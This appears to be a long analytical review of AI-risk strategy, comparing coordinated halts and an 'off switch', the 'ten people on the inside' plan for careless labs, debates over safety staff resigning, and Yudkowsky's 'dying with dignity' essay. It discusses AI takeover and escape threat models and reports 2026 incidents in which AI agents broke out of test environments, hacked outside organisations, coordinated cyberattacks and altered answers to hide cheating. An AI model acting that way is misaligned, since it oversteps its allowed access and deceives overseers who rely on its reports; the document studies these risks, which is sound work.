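### An off switch for AI

Barnett and Scher base their recommendation on a comparison of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each for several dangers, including loss of control (their term for misaligned takeover) and bad lock-in, in which something like a worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent.

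| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement, much as they do now | High | Mid | Mid |
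| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects | Mid | High | Mid |

The National Project fails if any one of many things goes wrong. The US would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid war and align a superintelligence. It would then have to turn its lead into lasting control over other countries without anyone at home using the same AI to seize power.

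Barnett and Scher don't think the Light-Touch scenario can last. They expect foreign governments to steal advanced models from companies that can't protect them, and they expect the US government to step in once AI matters enough to national security. Threats of sabotage might slow AI development for a while, but only if each country can monitor its rivals' projects and sabotage them in time. Security would have to be weak enough to allow this sabotage but strong enough to keep terrorists out.

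That leaves the halt, which they say might have to last decades. For now, they ask for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries stop dangerous AI projects if they decided to. A government could support this without accepting that AI is likely to kill everyone, since the same tools would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. Some of the work would also be useful in other scenarios. For example, any US project would need to know how advanced its rivals were and would want to keep its models from spreading.

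The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments of how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about, not how hard it would be to reach. They do list difficulty as a disadvantage of the halt, along with slower benefits from AI and the lack of a full plan for what comes afterwards. They also admit that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. For savable probability, the table supports the claim that coordinated worlds are safer but doesn't show whether anyone can make them much more likely.

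### Whether coordination is within reach

Many critics of Plan A think nobody can. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industrial resources behind it. It also says China is behind in several critical areas and would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

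Plan A partly answers this, since it counts chips, which are one of those resources. A slowdown with inspections would hold China back too. But chips have many peaceful uses, so limiting them is much more expensive than limiting warheads.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the US and China would disagree about who should be ahead, a harder problem that better inspections wouldn't solve. China would like Plan A because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the US kept a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as a way to hold it down.

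Kokotajlo's best reply is that a lead in AI is worth less than a lead in nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks its own AI would more likely than not turn on it under current conditions. A president who believed that would give up little by letting China catch up, while one who didn't would probably see Plan A as a surrender. Friedman's objection is therefore strong as long as leaders do not take the danger seriously, and it is hard to predict how long that will be.

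Historical precedents give some support to both sides. The START treaties show that bitter rivals can inspect each other's most important weapons for years. Kokotajlo mentions the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He thinks Plan A would look more like that cooperation than like a single treaty. But those countries had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and they stopped cooperating soon after it was defeated. The AI Futures Project wants more research on how often past agreements broke down, and on how China's leaders would see a deal like Plan A.

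In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June 2026 of an agreement to control AI arms. Much has happened since, but most of it has been statements. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of the need for joint guardrails without giving details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US,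 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the commitments are voluntary and don't involve China.

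Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes a compact that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI.

None of these steps obliges a government to limit AI development or lets one country inspect another's data centres, commitments which both Plan A and an off switch would need. But they show that political will can grow quickly, as did the response after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand employees of AI companies then signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down and should coordinate on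 it, and that both companies more or less endorsed it.

Kokotajlo also now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until the US and China make a deal. He thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing it would slow them as well. If he is right, coordination could start without solving Friedman's bargaining problem, and an outside auditor at an American company would be a small step in that direction.

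### Whether coordinated worlds need the help

If governments do coordinate on AI, safety researchers might no longer be short of money or colleagues. A government worried enough to sign a coordination deal would probably pay for a great deal of safety work itself. On this view, well-coordinated worlds will turn out well anyway, and anyone preparing for them now is wasting effort that is badly needed for reckless worlds.

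But Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if countries follow it, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI takeover under an earlier version at 7%. On the logistic curve, a small push at 85% survival is worth about half as much as one at 50%, and at 93% it is worth about a quarter as much. Work inside a coordinated world would therefore still be useful, though less so than in a world with even odds of survival. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D.

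That conclusion applies mainly to researchers. The safer coordinated worlds are, the more a campaigner achieves by making them more likely. The same is true of an engineer who builds monitoring equipment, if having it ready makes a deal more likely.

Government money might also arrive too late for some of the work. The supplement on transparency identifies bad decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying failure. Soon after signing a deal, officials would have to set the first limits on AI and judge the first safety cases, using whatever methods and experts were already available. People who had prepared before the deal could greatly influence those decisions, even if thousands of better-funded researchers joined them a few years later.

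### Recommending an unlikely plan

Overall, Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve these problems in time. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that he and his co-authors know they face a gridlocked Congress and an administration that has only recently come to support AI safety. He still thinks good advice is worth giving.

There are practical reasons too. Alexander says Kokotajlo wanted the plan to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, people can ask whether it would end any better. Working through a plan year by year can also reveal where it would fail. Kokotajlo gives the example of Japanese officers who war-gamed their attack before the Battle of Midway and lost one game to an ambush from the north. They dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, and then lost the real battle in much the same way.

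The plan may also be useful if governments adopt only part of it. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Greenblatt, who thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because verification and openness would provide much of the benefit on their own and a poor version could lead to a better one.

Publishing a plan can do harm even if the plan is unlikely to be carried out. Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A while it was being written, worries that presenting a deal as the way out of a race with China strengthens the idea of such a race. He would rather challenge that idea directly, because nobody wins a race to build something they can't control. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right, but says Plan A uses the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms.

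## The case for working on poorly governed worlds

Even Plan A rates a race at close to full speed as more likely than the deal it recommends. If that is right, companies will probably hurry while governments do little, which is one reason to prepare for such a future. Another reason is that few people will be working on safety where it matters most, since a careless company won't hire many people who worry about losing control of AI.

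An extra person working on safety can do more good in a world where few others do, even if humanity's odds are much worse there. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, the leading company has 1,000 people working on safety, and humanity has an 80% chance of survival. In the other, the company has ten such people and the chance is 10%. If each doubling of the safety staff adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, adding one person to the smaller team does more than fifty times as much good as adding one to the larger team. If the chance of survival in the second world were only 2%, adding a person there would still do nearly twelve times as much good. The advantage disappears only when that chance falls to about one in 600.

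The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that ten people are enough to get something done. Critics doubt that assumption more than any other part of the argument.

### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm misaligned AI could do, gave the best-known version of the argument in January 2025. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguishes four situations, mainly by how much an AI developer will do about misalignment:

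- In the safety case regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try fairly hard to get around its safety measures. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably make this much caution impractical.
- A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
- A rushed unreasonable developer makes little effort and is bad at carrying out the safety measures it does attempt.
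- In an existential war, the developer's side would as soon lose to AI as to its enemy, so it accepts much greater risks.

Shlegeris's scenario involves a rushed unreasonable developer where about ten people are seriously worried about misaligned AI. The company pays lip service to AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, perhaps least of all the possibility that a model is scheming against the people who built it.

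The ten have no authority over their colleagues, and the company keeps them because firing them would be more trouble than tolerating them. They have some freedom because the company still works like a start-up, where people who want to do something can often just do it. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. Whatever they introduce must use few resources and must not make anyone else's job harder, or the company will undo it.

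Within those limits, they can try to do what a responsible company would do. They can gather evidence of danger that might change minds, make the company's AI less likely to escape or cause a disaster, and work towards a model that people could trust to take over some of the safety research.

Shlegeris thinks researchers should aim at this bleak case partly because it is realistic. If advanced AI comes soon, at least some of the leading companies may have no more political will than this. He also thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a comfortable lead. A commenter on the post cautioned that the most likely future isn't always the best one to plan for.

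Much of the strategy concerns people outside the company, because most people who worry about AI will be there. They can do the slow research beforehand and develop methods that a small team could adopt on a small budget. If one careless company has a clear lead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research the leader could use, even if this makes their own systems somewhat less safe. If several companies are about level and only some are careless, worried staff at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, while people at the other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

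### Surviving without much competence

Working on poorly governed worlds helps only if people can survive in one. Karnofsky argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that they might. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above roughly 10% even if the field working on the problem stopped growing, gained no influence and came up with no surprising ideas.

Karnofsky argues that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who calls it nearly certain needs strong evidence, and he had not found any. He also thinks people expect success to look tidier than it does. In his view, most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, are a mess up close. Flawed protections may still work, just as a mosquito net full of holes may still save someone from malaria.

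A good result would still take luck. People would first need AI systems of roughly human ability that do what their developers intend. Karnofsky thought this might be easy or very hard. The difficulty would depend on how accurately training rewards good behaviour, and on whether a model more naturally learns what its supervisors want or how to fool them. It would also help if developers checked each step of a model's work instead of only the result, and if capable systems didn't tend to develop ambitions of their own.

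With enough luck on those points, trustworthy AI systems could greatly outnumber untrustworthy ones. They might then find a way to align stronger systems that takes few resources, help produce evidence of danger that governments couldn't ignore, or make computers secure enough to contain even very capable AI.

Karnofsky lists three common reasons for thinking this hopeless. AI may go far beyond human ability before anyone can make much use of human-level systems. Systems may develop dangerous ambitions by the time they reach human level. And a few misaligned systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He thought each reason was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%. People might survive even if one were right, so this fits his estimate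 of more than 10%, but the risk of failure is still large.

In early 2023, developers trained their best models mostly by having them predict text, and used only a little reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. Karnofsky considered this favourable and guessed, correctly, that it wouldn't last. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard way of training models on human feedback. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that developers now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggest the danger of this is no longer only theoretical.

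Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described such incidents in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). The AI agents coordinated their cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated on their tasks. Karnofsky had hoped that roughly human-level AI systems would find it too hard to coordinate against people, but these agents seem to have already done so to some extent.

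The pace of progress also looks less favourable. Christiano thinks that once AI can do all AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Karnofsky relied heavily on conversations with Christiano in 2023, so Christiano's change of mind removes some of the support for Karnofsky's picture.

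On the other hand, Karnofsky deliberately assumed that neither the field nor its influence would grow, and both have grown a good deal. His hope that evidence of danger would bring better standards has also partly come true. After the incidents of 2026, the Security Council met to discuss AI and companies made voluntary commitments.

### What ten people could get done

Many of Shlegeris's critics accept that a leading company could be this careless but doubt that the ten would have the resources or influence he assumes.

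A commenter who had argued for raising the computing estimate to 3% reasoned that a leading company might have around 1,000 researchers, so ten of them could expect about 1% of its computing power. They could get somewhat more because several of their projects, such as adapting a model to give forecasts and advice, would be easy to justify for other reasons.

Rohin, a commenter with experience at Google, also started from 1% but lowered the estimate to about 0.3%, because safety work generally needs less computing power than building more capable models. The company also presumably values safety work less than its other research, or more people would already be doing it. Rohin still thought a team could do useful work with 0.3%, so the tenfold difference between the estimates doesn't matter much.

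OpenAI's record somewhat supports the lower figure. In 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If that meant 5% of the 2023 amount each year, the team's share would have dropped below 3% of the total once the company doubled its computing power. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The team had a public promise from its employer, which Shlegeris's ten would not have.

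Influence is a harder problem than computing power. Rohin's biggest objection was that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, since even getting information means bothering people on other teams. Another commenter added that people at a busy company get something barely working and move on, so they need a good reason to risk breaking it. Defenders of the scenario replied that Google's systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally, which is easier to change.

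A company could also shut the ten out without firing them. It could keep teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are too much trouble to hire. As AI takes over more of the research, the company could move the important work to a small, trusted group. It could also stop the ten from publishing what they find, which would make it hard to gather evidence that changes minds outside the company. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff there who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

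There was more agreement about who the ten would have to be. Rohin thought that a well-chosen group might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. A defender of the scenario accepted that some of the ten would need drive and political skill unusual in the field.

This weakens the argument from neglect. An eleventh person at a careless company is worth fifty times as much as a thousand-and-first at a careful one only if the eleventh can change something, and many good researchers couldn't. This objection applies less to outside research. If a method developed now needs few resources, a more capable group of ten could still use it at the careless company later, provided someone inside wants it.

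### Staying or leaving

Worried employees have had to decide for themselves how much they can change. That question became a public argument in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and called on other staff to rethink their work.

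His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to do so later. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what one insider expects from the race than of any failure by Anthropic's safety staff.

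The evidence from OpenAI is more damaging. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several earlier departures, including the head of safety systems. The company had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, the successor to Superalignment, after 16 months. These changes support critics who doubt that safety staff would have much influence at a company in a hurry. They also leave fewer safety staff, so each capable person who stays may matter more.

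In October, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff at the leading AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of getting the next model out. He writes that for years he believed whatever let him carry on with work he loved, and asks whether others are now doing the same.

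He also quotes Coxon on the fatalism inside the companies. Coxon says people there accept that the race is happening and conclude that the best they can do is make their own work as safe as possible. That is very close to Shlegeris's strategy. A strategist would call this preparing for the most likely world, but Bengio thinks it helps make that world likely. If thousands of talented researchers take the race as given and join the companies running it, they do help keep it going.

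Bengio is partly recruiting for his own alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a prominent example of someone who agrees about the danger but has stayed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he publicly backed Coxon's warning. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma many of these people feel: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

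Karnofsky, whose wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, has argued for judging jobs at AI companies by their results. Most people who build AI don't worry about extinction, so they will keep building it even if the few who do worry stay away. A worried person who joins may speed AI up only slightly and could do a lot of good. But he warns that an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and he sees no foolproof way to decide whether to trust its leaders.

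Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. But in early 2025 he thought Anthropic already had many people who would try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add much less. By that reasoning, Coxon's departure did little harm. But Anthropic may not stay cautious. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that the company has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control its models' risks. Worried staff can therefore no longer hold it to that promise.

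The benefits of leaving are harder to estimate, and they probably don't rise steadily with the number of people who go. Coxon reached a huge audience, but the twentieth person to resign in the same way will reach far fewer people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If more than a few people leave but most stay, the main effect might be to weaken the safety teams.

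Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, without giving up on the companies. Today, a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing, and Benton doubts that governments will restrain something they cannot see. An outside assessor can show governments what is happening inside a company without helping to build the next model, though it can report only on what the company lets it examine.

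### Whether a race is already lost

These choices matter much less if a race ends in disaster whatever insiders do. Kokotajlo and MIRI's governance researchers come close to saying so. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that if the staff at a company that bad can't make things go well, they might still prevent a few of the very worst outcomes.

Christiano's recent warnings make the question more urgent. When he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, he said in one of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies went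 ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how winnable he thinks a race is. If AI could take over within the year only by being superintelligent, the risk of takeover at full speed must be between 10% and 33%, and the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists must be between about 30% and 100%. That range runs from contested worlds at the bottom to lost ones at the top. The true figure is probably higher than this estimate, because takeover could also come after the year ends.

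Christiano's other statements point towards the upper part of the range. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of preventing this. Several approaches together might do better, but he describes the present plan as largely a hope that AI systems will solve the problem during the rapid acceleration.

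Still, he joined the board because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. He thinks developers can do a lot on their own by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence of danger and working towards common standards. But he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. He sees work inside a racing company partly as a way to make that coordination possible.

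His position is much stronger than that of Shlegeris's ten employees. He sits on the board's safety committee, which can halt a model's release, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Tyler Whitmer, the guest in that interview, worries that the committee's members may not stand up to commercial pressure. If people with that much formal power can't slow a company down, ten employees with no formal power are unlikely to do so.

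Christiano's most practical warning is about security. If a company slowed down today to work on safety, as in Plan C, he thinks a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which could take six to twelve months, though he admits that few people share his view. If he is right about the thefts, anyone preparing for a race should worry about security at least as much as alignment, because theft could erase the lead that gives a company time for safety work.

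## Dying with dignity and playing to your outs

More than four years before Christiano's warnings, Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity would almost certainly lose. His April 2022 essay is about how to carry on after concluding this. Ladish reduces it to three claims: humanity is very probably doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; people should still raise the log odds of survival as far as they can; and the way to keep doing so is to think of it as dying with dignity. Ladish accepts the forecast and the goal for the sake of argument, and objects only to the mindset. Other readers have attacked all three.

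### What counts as dignity

Yudkowsky was partly trying to solve a problem of motivation. At the flat bottom of the logistic curve, a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival still leaves it near 0%, so it is hard to stay motivated. He therefore proposed a goal that people could reach. They would measure progress in humanity's log odds of survival, and each doubling of the odds, or one bit, would count as one point of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%.

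One of Yudkowsky's examples was the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, this work would let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, warn managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would reply that the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind, and they would go ahead. He still thought it better for humanity to die after a warning than without anyone having looked. He also thought it better that MIRI had tried and failed to solve alignment than not tried, because nobody could have known beforehand that a serious attempt wouldn't be enough.

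These examples blur two meanings of dignity. In everyday speech, a heroic failure can be dignified even if it never had a chance. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a warning earns points only if managers might have listened and listening might have helped. He also said that anyone who earns humanity one point earns a hundred for themselves, which rewards people for trying even when they change almost nothing.

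The score gives nobody a reason to stop working, but Yudkowsky admitted that he was trying a little less hard than before. He had fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was about 50%, because effort made the most difference then. That is a sensible way to ration effort, but it follows from caring about the probability of survival rather than the score. If every dignity point were equally valuable, a point earned when the chance of survival was 1% would justify as much sacrifice as one earned when it was 50%.

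### Whether he meant it

The essay ends with an imaginary reader asking whether all of it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then says it is rather a preview of what he might need to say later if things got that desperate. When the reader asks how to choose between those answers, he tells them to work out what is true. A MIRI colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares approved, that the only jokes were that exchange and the title, which announced dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy.

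Yudkowsky had also been using the phrase for months. Ladish collected examples from six conversations that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. In the earliest, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the field's researchers if he were in charge. He said that he didn't know, that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably meant trying to die with more dignity on the mainline.

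In another of the conversations, he ranked some of the ways developers might fail, from most to least dignified. They could train an AI on the test meant to check it, carry on after the AI fails it, or have no such test at all. Each step down the ranking removes a chance to notice the problem, so here the everyday and technical meanings of dignity agree fairly well.

Not all of his colleagues were as gloomy. When one of them surveyed MIRI's researchers in 2021, the five who replied put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave humanity a 30% or better chance of success, which is far from the bottom of the curve.

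### Being ready for luck

Yudkowsky expected to be wrong about many things, since nobody has ever built a superintelligence. Most of those mistakes would make matters worse, just as someone who is fundamentally wrong about rocketry usually gets an earlier explosion, and hardly ever a rocket that lands in the right place on half the fuel. But occasionally a mistake helps. People can't choose which helpful mistake they will get, so they should do sound work in the world they expect, even though they don't expect it to be enough, and be ready to use any luck they get.

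For example, Yudkowsky wanted a machine-learning team he could trust not to publish its findings. He had only a few ideas for it to test, and he called them stupid. But he thought people would plausibly need such a team in any world where something went unexpectedly right, so it was worth building before anyone knew what that something was. For the same reason, his MIRI colleague suggested building groups that were very good at running experiments. The colleague also recommended listing the more plausible miracles in advance, along with the evidence that would show one was happening, so that people could react quickly.

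A commenter on Ladish's post compared this to programming. When programmers don't know where the bugs are, they tidy up the code, which makes any bug easier to find. The commenter also gave the best argument for using the word "dignity". If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't choose between them by asking which is more likely to save the world, but they may still be able to tell which is saner and more careful. Choosing the saner plan over many decisions could add up to a real improvement.

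That only works if someone's sense of dignity is a good guide to survival. As the commenter acknowledged, a person who thinks dignity means not making a fuss will misjudge plans.

### Lies, panic and ethical rules

Much of the essay warns readers against using the end of the world as an excuse to behave badly. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to lie about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and donors giving. He replies that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or each other. If unexpected hope did appear, they would need many people to believe them quickly, despite having misled those people for years.

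His argument against public panic is similar. People who run through the streets wailing give onlookers the impression that only those who can't control their emotions believe in the danger. That makes it harder to persuade anyone later, when it might matter. He advises having the breakdown at home, or with a friend. But he doesn't think fear of causing panic is a reason to keep quiet. He tried for a while not to alarm people, and it didn't particularly work.

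Yudkowsky illustrates breaking ethical rules with the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who calculate the consequences immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the damage to their cause, and what happens to a society where nobody's savings are safe. Others count only the help to the poor, because the rest doesn't look to them like a "consequence". He tells this second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

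His pessimism gives him a further reason to reject desperate schemes. If a scheme won't save the world anyway, whoever carries it out gives up their principles for nothing. Someone who thinks the scheme has a real chance of working can't use this argument and has to rely on the one about trust and hidden consequences.

One reader objected that people should break a rule if doing so offered even a one in 100,000 chance of success. Another replied that people judge such tiny gains so badly that they often mistake a harm for a benefit. The arithmetic supports the reply, because a one in a thousand chance that the same act lowers humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would cancel the gain, and hardly anyone could rule out a risk that small.

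### Log odds as a goal

Log odds always rise when probability rises, so both measures rank projects in the same order if people compare them from the same starting point and use each project's overall chance of success. For example, a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% beats one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.15% on either measure.

Dignity points and probability of survival can give different rankings when people add up gains made in different worlds. Raising survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 60% is worth about 0.58 bits but adds 100 times as much probability. If the two worlds are equally likely and a researcher can help in only one, they would earn more dignity points in the nearly hopeless world, but should choose the other if they mainly want people to survive.

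Averaging log odds also penalises uncertainty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average dignity would turn it down.

Such a person might even avoid information. Suppose the coin has already landed and someone offers to reveal the result. Learning it doesn't change anyone's chance of survival, but it lowers the expected score by about 0.8 bits. Maximizing the expected score would be a terrible rule to follow literally, since much of Yudkowsky's strategy depends on noticing good luck early.

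A comment on *Dissolving AI Risk* makes a related point about geometric averages, which work by averaging the logarithms of probabilities. If there is a 99% chance of a world where disaster is certain and a 1% chance of a world with no risk, the geometric average of the risk is zero. The ordinary average gives the sensible answer, 99%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post that considers log odds as a scale for extinction risk, says it hasn't made a good case for minimising them.

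Yudkowsky's defence, in reply to the commenter, is that log odds are only a short-term guide and that people should maximise probability itself in the long run. He compared the situation to a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The bet has a positive expected value, but a gambler who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has only about a one in 840 chance of having any money left. Anyone who expects more chances to bet should risk only part of what they have.

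Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and someone proposes a plan with a 51% chance of doubling the odds and a 49% chance of reducing them to zero. Taken alone, the plan raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.102%. But if ten other projects will each double the odds, humanity's chance will be about 51% without the plan and only about 34% with it, so protecting the log odds is the right policy in that case.

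The defence therefore depends on those other gains arriving. With only three more doublings, the reckless plan still comes out very slightly ahead. Yudkowsky himself expected only a handful of projects contributing a few bits, followed by more bad news. The commenter also pointed out that anyone who expected a long run of gains should already put the chance of survival above 0.1%.

Log odds are more useful for discussing how much a piece of work helps. Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked this part. At the time, he put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%. He imagined a big breakthrough in alignment that might lower their estimates to 10% and 98%. Christiano would say the breakthrough had halved the risk, and Yudkowsky would say it had barely changed it. In log odds, their estimates would have moved by about 1.2 bits and 1 bit, so they would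 nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helped and disagree only about how bad things were to begin with.

Another commenter used the analogy of a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit gives someone about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on that gain while disagreeing about how many dials remain. But someone deciding whether to spend the night on this lock or a different one needs to know the number of dials. With three, the first digit improves the odds of a single guess from one in 1,000 to one in 100, while with ten they are still only one in a billion. So log odds can help people judge the work done on a problem, but they are a poor guide to which world a person should work on.

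The essay also encouraged people to ask each other for their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, a habit Yudkowsky came to dislike. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says that most people don't have the training to give a meaningful number, and that the figure now works like a kind of astrological sign. A commenter replied that the habit was a predictable result of an essay that discussed success in terms of remote log odds, but that making the discussion more serious was worth it.

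### Ladish's reply

Ladish dislikes what the phrase "dying with dignity" brings to mind. He notes that a web search for it turns up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and the phrase makes him picture someone peaceful who has stopped fighting. A card player looking for an out also knows that the game is probably lost, but stays engaged until it ends. Ladish wants to keep Yudkowsky's honesty about the odds without giving up the hope that helps him get up in the morning.

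To find outs, Ladish suggests looking for alignment methods that might succeed, exceptionally talented researchers, and policies that would buy time or calm the race. In the comments on his post, he said he didn't know of any outs, but knew some things that an out might require and was working on those.

That is an important part of his answer to the worry that people will pick a comforting assumption and plan around it. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right. Someone can reasonably choose one of them and work on it, even if they think the others are unlikely to happen in time.

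Suppose survival requires a working alignment method, enough time to use it, and a developer willing to wait. If each independently has a 10% chance, survival has a 0.1% chance. A campaigner who raises the chance of enough time to 20% doubles that to 0.2%, without having to believe that anyone will find the method or any developer will wait. If the other two requirements each had a 50% chance instead, the same campaign would raise the chance of survival from 2.5% to 5%. The campaign adds about one bit of log odds in both cases, but the increase in the probability of survival is 25 times as large in the second. Ladish's rule makes it reasonable to work on a necessary step, but it doesn't show that the step is the best use of anyone's time.

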